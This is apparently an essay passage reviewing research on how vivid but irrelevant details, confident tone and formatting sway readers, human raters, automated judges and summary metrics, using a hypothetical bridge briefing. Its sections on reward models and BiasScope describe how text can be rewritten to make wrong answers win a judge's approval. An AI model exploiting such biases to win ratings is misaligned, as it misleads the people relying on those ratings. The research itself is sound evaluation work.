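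In *Detrimental Effects of Seductive Details on Multiple Text Inference Generation* (2020), Johnson, Braasch and Kreuz tested these predictions with two texts about El Niño. Readers who had seen seductive details were worse at judging whether certain conclusions followed from the two texts together. This task is more like a minister's work than listing main ideas is, because the gauge result is useful to him only alongside the cost of closing the bridge, which may be on another page or in another document.

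A fourth explanation is that irrelevant details take up working memory, which can hold only a few things at once and which people need for connecting the relevant details. The newer meta-analysis supports this, since mental effort that doesn't help learning accounted for most of the effect. However, Tislar and Steelman found no difference in how much mental effort students said a lesson had taken, whether or not they had seen seductive details. Their measure was a single question on a seven-point scale, so it could have missed a modest difference.

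They also recount a 2019 study in which the details did harm only when nobody had told the learners that they were irrelevant. If that holds up, much of the damage comes from readers trying to work out how the story fits. It would also suggest an easy remedy, since a briefing could put the lorry driver's story in a box marked "background, no bearing on tonight's decision". Having to use that label might also lead the writer to drop the story.

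Knowledge of the subject and a good working memory also seem to protect readers. In a few of the studies that Tislar and Steelman cite, such readers did better with the details than without them. An engineer who became transport minister could probably read the lorry story without harm. A minister who took over the department last week is at more risk, and he also depends most on the briefing.

### Is it the interest or the extra words?

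Adding a story to a text also makes it longer. The seductive version in the insect experiment was nearly 40% longer than the plain one, so its readers may have missed main ideas simply because they had more to read. Tislar and Steelman list several differences of this kind between versions that could explain the results. Interesting sentences, for example, tend to be long and may be harder to read. Some researchers used details that were relevant after all, or added them to texts that were already interesting. Many didn't explain how they decided what counted as interesting.

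Their own experiment avoided several of these problems. They gave 132 students a lesson on plate tectonics with 987 words of core content. One version added nothing, another added 458 words of dull, unimportant detail, and the third added 464 words of interesting, unimportant detail. The dull and interesting additions had almost the same reading level and the same rating for importance. Half of the students also received a list of what they were supposed to learn.

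Among students with the list, those who read the interesting details averaged 8.78 out of 10 on the core content, compared with 9.60 for those who read the dull details and 9.44 for those who read the plain lesson. Length can't explain the lower score, because the dull version was just as long and didn't lower scores. Among students without the list, the type of detail made no reliable difference.

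Tislar and Steelman had expected the opposite, because a list of objectives should help students ignore anything not on it. The list did raise scores overall. The odd result may have arisen because the test was too easy. The average score was about 9 out of 10, which left little room for differences between groups, and each group had only about 20 students. The experiment is fair evidence that interest can do harm by itself, but it also shows that the harm is hard to produce reliably.

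### Does vividness persuade?

A reader can remember a vivid but irrelevant detail for years and still judge the matter correctly. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross argued in 1980 that vivid information influences people more than dull information, partly because it comes to mind more easily. Two years later Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence and concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all" (quoted in Blondé and Girandola, 2016, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*). Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, found that vividness often had no effect on attitudes, sometimes strengthened them and sometimes weakened them. Even so, *beyond the obvious*, a later paper on how people process vivid information, treats it as established that such information has disproportionate weight in judgement.

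People may still believe that vividness persuades because the idea is intuitive. Blondé and Girandola describe two experiments in which people considered a vivid message more persuasive than a plain one, although it changed their attitudes no more than the plain one did. A rater asked which of two briefings is more compelling could therefore sincerely choose the vivid one and be wrong about its effect on readers, including the rater.

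Blondé and Girandola then pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. On average, vividness moved attitudes by 0.31 of a standard deviation and intentions by 0.39, which they call small to medium. When they left out the most extreme results, the figures fell to 0.17 and 0.22. Even these may be too high, because Blondé and Girandola had to exclude studies that reported a non-significant result without giving the averages behind it, and those studies are the most likely to have found no effect. Taylor and Thompson were therefore too sceptical about whether the effect exists, but "weak" still describes it fairly well.

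Most participants were students, and many of the messages were about health or tried to sell something. The experimenters measured people's opinions of a product or habit, or their intentions, but not their behaviour. The vivid material was always about the topic of the message. A photograph of a damaged lung in a leaflet against smoking is both vivid and relevant, so its success is weak evidence that the lorry driver's escape would sway the transport minister.

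Some researchers expect vividness to help when it illustrates the argument and to backfire when it doesn't. In one older experiment, people who heard a vivid recording of an editorial agreed with it less than people who heard an abstract version, and the researchers thought the vivid details had distracted listeners from the main point. Blondé and Girandola looked for this pattern across the studies they analysed and didn't find it. They found larger effects in studies where people remembered more of the message, though only eight studies of attitudes had measured memory. If the effect depends on memory, a story could influence a minister's decision more if he makes it a week later than if he makes it with the page in front of him.

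### Anecdotes against statistics

A briefing can include a striking case that points one way and a table of figures that points another. Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, pooled 61 papers comparing how well anecdotes and statistics persuade people. Anecdotes were more persuasive when people were emotionally engaged, for example because the threat was severe, the subject was health or the issue affected them personally. Statistics were more persuasive when engagement was low, as with a mild threat or a problem that affected other people.

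It's unclear from the meta-analysis whether an anecdote or statistics would persuade a minister more. A bridge that might collapse is a severe threat, which favours the anecdote, but the minister won't be driving over it, which favours the statistics. Many decisions that reach the top of a government combine high stakes with personal distance in this way.

The meta-analysis also compared only how persuasive two kinds of evidence are, not how they affect decisions. *UTA study* (Booth, 2020), a University of Texas at Arlington press release on the work, goes further and says that people who feel anxious and vulnerable base decisions on anecdotes instead of facts. An anecdote can also be evidence. A doctor can learn a little about a drug from one patient's reaction, but would be wrong to give it more weight than a trial with thousands of patients. The lorry driver's escape has no bearing on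 the crack, so it should be given no weight.

Much of this research tested people without professional training on unfamiliar tasks. *Stories vs Statistics* (2018) addressed this weakness by studying managers, whose training and professional duties might make them less susceptible. A related paper on accounting decisions gives reason to doubt this. Giberson, in *When Stories Compete with Statistics for Attention, Stories Win*, reports that even poor anecdotes had an overwhelming influence when they appeared beside relevant, authoritative statistics. Encouraging people to think of counterarguments reduced some of that influence, as did putting them in a more scientific frame of mind.

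### How irrelevant facts weaken relevant ones

Irrelevant facts can affect a judgement even when they aren't vivid or memorable. In 1981 Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Ronald Lemley asked people to predict a student's grades. People told only that the student studied 31 hours a week predicted high grades, and people told only that he studied 3 hours predicted low ones. When the description also included facts that others had judged useless for predicting grades, such as how many plants he kept, the predictions moved towards the average. Psychologists call this the dilution effect, because the useless facts seem to water down the useful one.

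Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, repeated the test by asking 160 students to predict the grades of a student called Robert. Some learned only how many hours he studied. Others also learned, for example, that he was cheerful, that he played tennis or racquetball three or four times a month, and that he had never dated anyone for longer than two months. In an earlier test, at least 80% of people had rated each of these extra facts as worthless for predicting grades. Tetlock and Boettger told some students that they would have to explain their impressions in a recorded interview, and promised the rest confidentiality.

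The average grade at the university was about 3.0 out of 4.0. The table gives the average distance between the students' predictions and 3.0, so a larger number means they relied more on the study hours.

| | Study hours only | Study hours and irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers confidential | 0.575 | 0.315 |
| Interview expected | 0.62 | 0.11 |

The irrelevant facts reduced the effect of the study hours by 45% when the answers were confidential, and by 82% when students expected an interview. The second figure is more worrying for government, because ministers and officials constantly have to justify their decisions. Notes by the students who expected an interview show that they worked hard to find a use for every fact. One decided that Robert's short relationships were a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades, and another took his cheerfulness as a sign that he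 was superficial. These students also made better use of extra facts that were relevant, so having to explain themselves made them use more of the material but did not make them better at choosing it.

Dilution of this size would reverse the minister's decision about the bridge. The silent gauge should lower his estimate of the chance of a crack from 10% to 1.4%. If irrelevant facts undid 82% of that change, he would end up at about 8%. Closing the bridge is the better choice whenever the chance is above 5%, so he would close it, just as he would have without the gauge result. This is only an illustration, because guessing a grade and estimating the chance of a crack are different tasks. But it shows how the minister could read and remember the right fact in a briefing without it changing his decision.

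Dull padding could have the same effect as a good story, since the detail about Robert's racquetball is dull. Removing only the colourful material would not solve the problem.

Researchers disagree about why dilution happens. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes it partly to people's normal assumption in conversation that whatever they are told is relevant. That assumption is especially reasonable for a briefing, because its writer is supposed to have selected the contents. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because dilution still occurred when Tetlock and Boettger told their students that they might not find the information useful. But the warning was about the description in general and didn't identify which facts to ignore.

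Peters and Rothbart suggest in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* that people judge a case by how well it fits a type. Someone who studies 31 hours a week resembles a star student, and a few out-of-character details weaken the resemblance. Irrelevant details that fit the type can instead make people more confident. In a briefing on the bridge, a photograph of harmless surface rust might do this by making the bridge look more like one that is about to fail. An editor therefore can't assume that irrelevant material will only make readers more cautious.

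*Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* challenges the usual view that people go wrong when they combine good evidence with useless evidence. Calling the effect a mistake also needs justification, because nobody knows the correct grade for an imaginary student. Tetlock and Boettger respond that dilution also appears in laboratory games with coloured balls, where anyone can calculate the right answer.

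### Tests on officials and professional evaluators

Experiments on serving officials have mostly tested how well they use relevant facts, without studying the effect of vividness. For *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) recruited 191 employees from 22 US federal agencies, most of them in high-ranking posts. Each read short descriptions of six invented programmes and chose the highest cost at which they would support funding each one. The descriptions gave the number of people reached, the kind of result and how long it lasted. Toma and Bell varied these facts at random, so some versions of a programme did up to a thousand times as much good as others.

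The officials valued programmes with more impact more highly, but not in proportion. The elasticity of their valuations was 0.33, which means a programme with ten times the impact was worth only about twice as much to them. With an elasticity of 1, it would have been worth ten times as much. The descriptions contained no distracting details, and each of the three important facts had its own bullet point. Removing distractions from a briefing is therefore not enough to make readers give the relevant facts their full weight.

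Two changes to the presentation helped. Showing officials a stronger and a weaker version of the same programme side by side raised the elasticity by 0.26. A calculator that showed the yearly cost per beneficiary raised it by 0.20, using only numbers already on the page. With the side-by-side display, officials valued a programme with ten times the impact nearly four times as much. According to the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, the gain came from lower valuations of the weaker programmes and disappeared when officials went back to judging programmes without help. The decisions were also hypothetical, quick and free of politics.

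A larger experiment tested what local officials look for when they have many facts to choose from. Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, showed 1,713 employees of US cities and counties pairs of invented programmes, each with a table of 15 facts about the programme and its evaluation. The employees chose which programme, if any, to recommend. They were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme reported to have a large effect than one reported to have none. This difference was more than three times as large as that made by anything else in the table.

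These readers mostly ignored facts about the evaluation's method, even though such facts affect how much confidence the headline figure deserves. A programme evaluated by a randomised experiment scored only 2.2 points higher than one evaluated by a focus group, a difference small enough to be chance. Raising the number of people in the evaluation from 20 to 5,000 added 3.2 points. The result is closer to what happened with the Iraq dossier, where the striking claim reached readers and the dull information about its source did not, than to a case of irrelevant detail distracting readers, because the size of an effect is relevant to the choice.

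Employees also rated evaluations as more trustworthy, by a third of a standard deviation, when the programmes had large effects, even though only the reported effect had changed. They recommended programmes over 10 percentage points more often when a large effect was expressed as a percentage change than when the same kind of effect was expressed in percentage points. For instance, a rise from 2% to 3% is one percentage point, but it is also a 50% increase, which sounds much more exciting.

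Some of the results are reassuring. Practical facts that weren't vivid still influenced choices, such as whether the council supported a programme (political conditions were worth 8.9 points) and whether it could run on existing staff and budgets (5.4 points for existing processes in general). In pilot tests, Spohn and colleagues varied the tables from fewer than ten facts to more than twenty and saw no systematic change in people's choices. This suggests that extra material doesn't always overwhelm a reader, though all of it was about the programme, and a table is easier to search than prose. Only 0.7% of the people invited took part, so participants may have been unusually interested in evidence.

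Only one of these experiments used AI-written text. In 2024, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues worked with MIT Solve, an organisation that funds social enterprises, on *The Narrative AI Advantage?*. They asked 72 experts and 156 less experienced screeners to accept or reject 48 real applications to a health competition. Some screeners worked alone, some saw a recommendation from GPT-4, a now outdated language model, and some saw both the recommendation and the model's written reasons for it. Every screener had the full application and a countdown of two and a half minutes.

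Screeners with either kind of AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an application. Written reasons made no difference when the objection was factual, such as a product not having reached the prototype stage. When the objection was a matter of opinion, such as whether the application was good enough to be worth a reviewer's time, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with reasons. Experts were no more resistant than the others.

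Lane and colleagues measured decisions, so their experiment is the closest of these to an AI-written briefing. It didn't test vividness or irrelevance, because the model's reasons were about the application and may often have been good. It also can't show whether the extra rejections were mistakes, since nobody knows which applications deserved to pass. The result does suggest that fluent text influences readers most when they have no fact to check it against, as is the case for many of the judgements in a ministerial briefing. Records of mouse clicks give a little evidence about which screeners resisted the model's advice. When it recommended rejection on factual grounds, screeners who clicked around the page more were more likely to overrule it, particularly if they could see its reasons.

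## What do people reward when they rate AI-written text?

The officials and screeners in those experiments read to make a choice, even if it was hypothetical, whereas raters read to give a score. Most research on how raters score AI-written text uses chatbot answers, with some on summaries and almost none on briefings. Because it measures ratings, it provides only indirect evidence of what readers would understand or decide.

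### How raters work

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) recruited native English speakers through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks. For 30 pence per pair of answers, raters read a request and both answers and scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5. Median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than about 83 seconds on each pair. At 240 words a minute, that is enough time to read about 330 words, and some requests included a whole news article for the model to summarise.

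Hurried raters favour what they can judge at a glance, such as fluent sentences, a tidy layout and a good story. Checking a fact means opening another page. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. It warns that some voters may not read both answers carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting. It also lists a known bias in which the early part of an answer can have too much influence on the vote. A draft that opens with the dangling lorry has its liveliest material at the start, where a hurried rater looks.

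Raters also have no stake in the outcome and never find out whether an answer was right. Hosking and colleagues asked raters to imagine being the chatbot's user and to consider "how happy would you be" with each answer. That question suits a consumer product, but happiness on a first reading is close to enjoyment.

Raters often don't know who will read the text or why, so they fall back on qualities that suit almost any reader. The instructions may not help. In *First Tragedy, then Parse*, Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023) describe an OpenAI rating screen that asked people to rank answers from "best" to "worst". They argue that when one scale has to cover many qualities, strength in one can make up for weakness in another, and that raters tend to put fluency ahead of accuracy and consistency. Visitors to the French site at least know what they want the answers for, because they ask their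 own questions.

Omissions are the hardest thing for raters to see. Even a rater who has the source documents must read them and recognise which line matters. Hosking and colleagues showed their raters the news articles, but their list of ten possible errors doesn't include leaving out something important. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) proposes software that breaks a witness's testimony into short facts, then shows a lawyer which of them appear in each of two summaries and which appear in neither. This would at least show the rater any omitted facts, though somebody would still have to mark which ones are vital.

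### Errors that barely lower a score

Hosking and colleagues studied which faults affect a text's overall score. They collected 900 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some written by people and the rest by four language models. One group of raters marked each text for the ten errors, and a separate group gave it an overall score using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

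Refusing to answer lowered ratings the most. Factual errors and statements that misrepresented the source lowered them much less. A refusal is obvious from the first line, and raters agreed closely about which texts contained one (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed less about factual errors (0.64), which take much more work to find.

Irrelevant material lowered scores. Raters flagged it in between 2% and 7% of each system's texts, and only the rarest errors, found in under 1% of texts, made no measurable difference. This is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that ordinary raters object to padding when they notice it. But they were judging relevance to the request. If the request is to summarise the file on an old bridge, the lorry driver's escape is on topic, and the request doesn't make the silent alarm any more relevant than the escape.

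Some of the pairs deliberately included an answer to a completely different request. Raters gave that answer the lower score more than 97% of the time, so most of them were paying attention. They also marked these answers as having more factual errors and contradictions, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. A bad overall impression apparently affected judgements that should have been separate. A good impression could plausibly do the same, so a rater who enjoyed the lorry story might also give the briefing a higher score for relevance.

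### How confident wording hides mistakes

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write in a cautious or authoritative tone, or in simple or complex language. Raters checked 1,500 of the resulting texts for errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of them themselves. The table shows the share of texts in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

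| Tone | Raters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative texts had the most errors, and raters found the fewest in them. If the researchers' sample was typical and every error the raters flagged was real, raters caught 57% of the faulty texts in the cautious group and 9% in the authoritative group. Judging by the pay rate for this task, they had less than three minutes to check two texts against the whole list, and they were instructed to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia.

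The researchers' figures are rough. They checked about 60 texts in each style, so 24.6% is roughly 14 texts, and they concede that their judgements weren't strictly unbiased. The cautious texts also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. But the small sample can't explain a gap as wide as the one between 2.2% and 24.6%.

Overall scores rose with assertiveness as well, with a correlation of 0.68. It isn't clear which caused which, because better answers may also sound more confident. Still, the result suggests that writers who are honest about their uncertainty may get lower scores. Raters like these would probably have preferred "we judge" to "intelligence suggests" in Britain's 45-minute claim.

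Tone made no significant difference to how often raters noticed irrelevance. They found irrelevant material in 3.9% of the authoritative texts, and the researchers found it in 5.3%. Tone probably matters little here because raters can tell from the request and the answer whether a paragraph is off topic, whereas they have to look elsewhere to learn whether a claim is true. Judging relevance to a decision also tends to require outside information, so a rater who is good at spotting digressions could still miss the value of the gauge result.

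### Length, bold type and varied vocabulary

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) provides larger and more recent evidence from the French voting site. It analysed about 137,000 votes in French on answers from 116 models. It measured each answer's length, formatting and language at the time of the vote, then estimated how each feature related to winning, controlling for the other features and the model that wrote the answer.

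An answer with one standard deviation more bold type than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, which raises its chance from 50% to 52.6% if the two are otherwise equal. The same difference in length raised the chance to 52%, and in variety of vocabulary to 53.9%, so all three advantages are small. Bold type seemed to matter more in requests to summarise something, where it raised the chance to about 57%, but this figure comes from fewer than 3,000 votes, doesn't allow for length or language, and relies on an untested keyword method for recognising such requests. Of the 14 subjects compared, politics and government showed the strongest link between bold type and winning, although estimates for single subjects are also rough.

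Vocabulary is the least expected item on the list, since a voter has to read an answer to notice it. The measure counts the different words in each stretch of 50 words. The lorry story would raise the count with words like "parapet" and "cab", but an engineer's account of the girder would raise it too.

None of this proves that style swayed the voters. Stronger models may organise their answers better, so voters who prefer well-organised answers may partly be choosing good ones. When Zilinskas and colleagues removed the estimated effect of style, 36 of the 116 models moved at least ten places in the ranking. The new ranking didn't agree any better with independent tests of ability, and the correlation with the broadest test fell from 0.72 to 0.64. The researchers conclude that only an experiment that varies presentation and keeps content fixed could separate the two explanations.

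The link with bold type was much weaker among visitors who had asked at least one further question before voting (3% higher odds) than among those who voted after one answer (16%). Engaging with a text may make people less impressed by its formatting, but the two groups may also have differed from the start, because visitors chose for themselves whether to continue.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also found that length, sentiment and politeness each had limited influence in human preference data. The answers people chose were only slightly more positive in tone than the ones they rejected. Together, these results suggest that style influences raters' choices without dominating them. This influence is not always harmful. For example, putting "the alarm did not sound" in bold would help the minister notice it.

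### Do automated judges do any better?

An automated judge may have learned its preferences from people who get tired or bored. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines preference models, which include reward models and automated judges, and lists five things they tend to overvalue: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. It suggests that some of these biases came from the training data. For example, longer answers are often more thorough, so a model can learn to reward length itself.

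Judges may rate vague statements highly because such statements are hard to prove wrong. That bias works against vivid details, which are concrete. A judge with this bias might prefer "concerns about the structure persist" to either the lorry story or the gauge result, leaving the minister with a briefing that is neither interesting nor useful.

Correcting a bias can also create its opposite. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a significant length bias in every reward model it tested, but the direction varied. An older model preferred long answers, while some newer ones, whose developers had chosen the training data to remove that preference, would pick a short wrong answer over a correct one. A penalty for colourful writing could similarly mark down vivid details that are relevant to the decision.

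*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether an automated judge rewards interestingness. The researchers had one model rewrite wrong answers to appeal to a suspected bias while keeping them wrong, then checked whether a judge picked them more often. They report a "novelty bias", among others, which is a tendency to treat new or unusual information as more important or accurate than it is. A judge with this bias would presumably favour a briefing about a bridge that mentions colour-changing paint, even if nobody has applied the paint to that bridge. Across seven fairly small models, rewrites of all kinds raised the average error rate by 6.9 percentage points.

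Much of that may be due to length. On a second set of questions, the rewrites raised the error rates of two judges by about 20 points. When Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers back to their original length, the increase shrank to about 2 points. Cutting also removes some of the appealing material, so the effect that isn't due to length could be larger. However, they counted any increase in the error rate as confirming a bias, which is a lenient standard.

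They also built a harder test, on which four of five stronger models did no better than guessing. But they built it from examples that another model had already gotten wrong, so it is weak evidence of how often judges go wrong in ordinary use. The questions covered mathematics, coding, logic and general knowledge, and didn't include briefings.

Automated judges therefore seem to share people's bias toward length and layout. Whether they make it worse is unclear, because none of these studies had people and models judge the same rewritten texts. Saphra and colleagues cite research on machine translation in which crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks) agreed with experts less than automatic measures did. Replacing a rater who has 83 seconds with a model might therefore be an improvement, even if the model favors lists.

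### Lay readers and experts

Members of the public can prefer an AI summary to a professional's. *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026) gave 275 people in Australia two summaries of the same medical consultation, one by an AI system and one by a clinician. About 71% would rather have received the AI version, and 62% found it more empathetic or patient-centred. They judged empathy mainly by wording and style, not by clinical content. But the study used only one pair of summaries, so the result may reflect one clinician's terse writing.

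Specialists chose differently when they judged a different kind of summary. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), Lozano, Ihara and colleagues asked ten doctors, who averaged 21.9 years' experience, to each write a short review of the research on one clinical question. Three AI systems answered the same questions. Each doctor then judged all four summaries for five questions that colleagues had answered, without knowing who or what had written them.

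The doctors ranked the human summary first in 26 of 50 comparisons. They gave it 8.14 out of 10 for usefulness, compared with 7.34 for the best AI system, Anthropic's Sonnet. That difference could be due to chance, and the correctness scores were almost identical (9.14 and 9.12). The AI summaries date from early 2025, so current models might do better.

The doctors' written comments are more revealing than the scores. They valued doses, contraindications (reasons not to give a treatment) and controversies that matter in practice. One doctor correctly identified the human summary but thought an AI version might be more useful because "it gave dosing ranges". A dose is dull to read but relevant to a doctor about to write a prescription. The doctors were less impressed by summaries that were superficial, focused too much on diagnosis or "provided rare details". Some wanted the writer to anticipate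 the questions a reader would have in the clinic.

This is the best evidence that some raters reward decision-relevant facts, but it doesn't show that their expertise was the reason. The doctors spent more than 120 hours on 200 assessments, or about 36 minutes per summary. They knew the readers would be clinicians, and their scoring sheet deducted points for missing concepts and unnecessary information. A lay group given the same time and scoring sheet might have improved a good deal too, but Lozano and colleagues didn't include one. The complaint about rare details comes from free comments, so it can't show how heavily the doctors weighed such details.

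Experts also rely on surface cues. Some of the doctors gave weight to citations of famous people in their field and articles from top journals. Such citations are often a fair sign of good evidence, but a summary could include them and still leave out the dose.

Readers who use research in their work say they value interest and relevance about equally. In *Man vs. Machine*, Keenan, Koo and colleagues (2024) surveyed 366 people in eleven African and Asian countries for the International Food Policy Research Institute. Before reading anything, participants rated how much they cared about various qualities in a policy blog. A title that "sparks my curiosity" averaged 4.5 out of 5, the same as relevance to their work, and clear recommendations averaged 4.7. The participants were meant to be a non-technical audience, but 80% had a master's degree or a doctorate.

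Each participant then read a blog about a piece of food research, written by either researchers or ChatGPT. Keenan and colleagues told participants who had written it, sometimes falsely. Among those who believed researchers had written it, the AI versions scored about 0.2 points lower than the researchers' versions on a scale from 0 to 4. The gap disappeared among those who believed they were reading AI text, so the ratings depended on both the text and who people thought had written it.

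Scores for visual presentation fell the most, by 0.40, although Keenan and colleagues had standardised the format. Scores for the range of views, level of detail, tone, length and how much the title sparked curiosity also fell. Relevance to the reader's work fell by only 0.11 and the relevance of the recommendations rose by 0.08, and either change could be due to chance. People therefore marked the AI blogs down mainly for how they came across. The layout was almost unchanged, so its lower score looks like another case of a general impression affecting a separate judgement.

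### When ratings and influence part

Despite the lower scores in Keenan and colleagues' experiment, participants were about as likely to say they would use an AI-written blog in making decisions as a human-written one. The study was too small to rule out a modest difference, and it measured intentions rather than actual use.

In *First Impressions* (2026), people used AI summaries alongside reviews by other users, and mostly said they trusted the reviews more. But the AI summary influenced them more than the reviews did about twice as often as they ranked it the stronger influence. Some were influenced by summaries they had marked as unhelpful. Similarly, a minister could dismiss the lorry story as padding and still close the bridge because of it.

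In the experiments on vivid messages described earlier, people made the opposite error and thought a message was more persuasive than it was. Ratings can therefore overstate or understate a text's influence, and a developer who has only the scores can't tell which.

### How far this evidence extends to vivid details

No known study varies vividness and decision relevance separately and records how people rate the resulting AI summaries. One may exist, but for now the case rests on related evidence about confidence, length and style.

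That evidence gives good reason to think that raters undervalue facts like the gauge result, but it supports the other half of the worry less well. Such facts are brief and plain, and their value depends on things a hurried stranger doesn't know. Raters missed most factual errors for similar reasons, even when told to look for them.

The evidence that raters overvalue stories like the lorry driver's is weaker. An anecdote adds content that a rater can notice and dislike, whereas confident wording changes how a text makes a claim. Hosking and colleagues' raters marked down material that strayed from the request, and some people may find a dramatic rescue out of place in an official document. The effects of style on votes were also small, and some automated judges rate vague text more highly, which is evidence against a preference for specific stories.

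The bridge briefing could be used to run the missing experiment. Researchers would write four versions, one with the lorry story, one with the gauge result, one with both and one with neither, and use neutral text to keep them the same length. Raters would compare the versions in pairs. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to their choices would then estimate how much the story and the gauge result each add to the reward. If the story added more, training a model on those scores would favour keeping the story and dropping the gauge result when there was room for only one.

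## Do standard evaluations of summaries measure relevance to a decision?

Researchers were scoring summaries long before chatbots could write them. Many of their methods compare a summary with one that a person wrote, have raters score separate qualities, or count the facts it contains, rather than asking raters which text they like better. These intrinsic evaluations score the text itself. An extrinsic evaluation scores how well readers perform a task after reading the text, such as making a decision.

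Most intrinsic evaluations of summaries are meant to capture some form of relevance or importance. This is usually salience, which is how important a piece of the source is judged to be for inclusion in a summary. Salience depends on the document and on whoever is judging it, so a fact can be highly salient yet have no bearing on the reader's decision.

### Matching the words of a reference summary

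The default automatic measure was for many years ROUGE, which counts the words or word sequences that a summary shares with one or more reference summaries. Suppose that an official who doesn't know about the minister's decision has written this reference summary of the bridge file: "Engineers suspect a crack in the main girder of the old bridge. In 1987 a lorry broke through the parapet." Two AI drafts, each 16 words long, compete for the minister's attention:

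- Draft A: "Engineers suspect a crack in the main girder. In 1987 a lorry broke through the parapet."
- Draft B: "Engineers suspect a crack in the main girder. The alarm on it stayed silent all night."

In its simplest form, ROUGE is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the draft. Draft A matches 16 of the 20 words and scores 80%, while Draft B matches nine and scores 45%. Draft B's second sentence contributes only the word "the". Yet the gauge result in Draft B was worth 5.3 to the minister, and the story in Draft A was worth nothing.

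If the official had known about the decision and mentioned the alarm in the reference summary, ROUGE would probably have favoured Draft B. ROUGE measures overlap with the reference, whether or not the shared text is about an accident. Its scores therefore depend on what the reference's writer thought was important, and that person may not know what the reader has to decide.

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) compared ROUGE and other automatic measures with experts' ratings of news summaries. For a randomly chosen pair of AI systems, the single-word version of ROUGE agreed with the experts about 71% of the time on which system's summaries were more relevant, compared with 50% for guessing. However, neither ROUGE nor the experts' ratings measured relevance to a decision.

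### What "relevance" means on a rating form

The experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four scales that many later studies adopted. Coherence measures how well the sentences build on one another, consistency measures whether the facts match the source, and fluency measures how well each sentence is written. Relevance means "selection of important content from the source", and raters were instructed to penalize repetition and excess information.

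A rater who follows these instructions carefully could still prefer Draft A. The bridge file may have ten pages on the lorry accident and one line on the alarm, and the rater can't tell from the form that a minister must decide tonight.

Even people who share this definition apply it differently. Fabbri and colleagues asked five crowdworkers and three people who had written papers on summarisation to rate 16 models' summaries of 100 news articles. The two groups' scores were almost uncorrelated. The experts agreed reasonably well only after a second round, in which they could see each other's scores, and they still disagreed most about relevance and coherence.

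One summary in the dataset, about the footballer Radamel Falcao, ended with an invitation to click for the latest Manchester United news. A person wrote it, and it was one of the references against which ROUGE compares AI drafts. Experts rated its relevance 2.3, and crowdworkers rated it 4.4. The researchers picked out this single example, but it shows that a rater can give high marks for relevance to a text that contains an advertisement.

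Testing on news articles also makes relevance look easier to achieve than it is, because journalists put the main news first. A baseline that copied the first three sentences of each article scored 4.14 for relevance, close to the best model's 4.27 and above the 3.77 for the human-written references. The file on a bridge isn't ordered by importance, so the line about the alarm could be on any page.

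Some later researchers have dropped the relevance scale because they couldn't get consistent answers. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, reports that agreement between raters on the four scales was about zero in earlier trials. The researchers kept coherence and consistency, which gave more reliable scores. Dropping relevance is a sensible way to get clean data, but tuning a system on the remaining scores would not reward it for choosing the right facts.

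Automated judges still use the old definition. The judging prompts in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) instruct the judge to rate how well a summary "selects important content from the source", without specifying a reader or decision. They also lower the score for irrelevant details, so a judge might penalise the lorry story if it identified it as irrelevant, but the prompts don't give it the information to do that.

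### Counting facts instead of words

Draft B could also lose marks under ROUGE for expressing the right fact in different words. The Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau proposed in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004), avoids this by comparing meanings. Several people summarise the same material, and annotators break their summaries into content units, each no longer than a clause. A unit's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. In one set of four summaries about the Lockerbie bombing, all four included the fact that two Libyans had been accused, which got a weight of 4, and three included the year of the indictment, which got a weight of 3.

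The score compares a summary with the best possible one of the same size:

Pyramid score = (total weight of the summary's units) / (highest total weight possible with that many units)

Suppose five people summarise the bridge file without knowing about the decision. All five mention the suspected crack, four mention the lorry, three mention the repair backlog, and one mentions the silent alarm. Draft A's two units have a total weight of 5 + 4 = 9, the highest possible for two units, so it gets a perfect score of 1. Draft B's total is 5 + 1 = 6, so it scores 6/9, or 0.67. If nobody had mentioned the alarm, its weight would be 0 and Draft B would score 5/9, or 0.56.

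The weights can also be unstable. Nenkova and Passonneau found that they needed at least five summaries for reliable scores. One summary about a crisis at Philippine Airlines scored 0.76 against three others but 0.52 against nine, because the larger group more often mentioned facts missing from that summary, such as the collapse of rescue talks with another airline. Using more summaries gives a steadier estimate of what people usually include, but it doesn't correct the low weight of a fact that people usually leave out because they don't know what it would be used for.

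Pyramid scoring could measure relevance to a decision, with the same arithmetic, if the people writing the summaries were told what the decision was about. If all five wrote for a minister deciding whether to close the bridge, and all included the crack and the alarm but not the lorry, Draft B would score 1 and Draft A would score 0.5.

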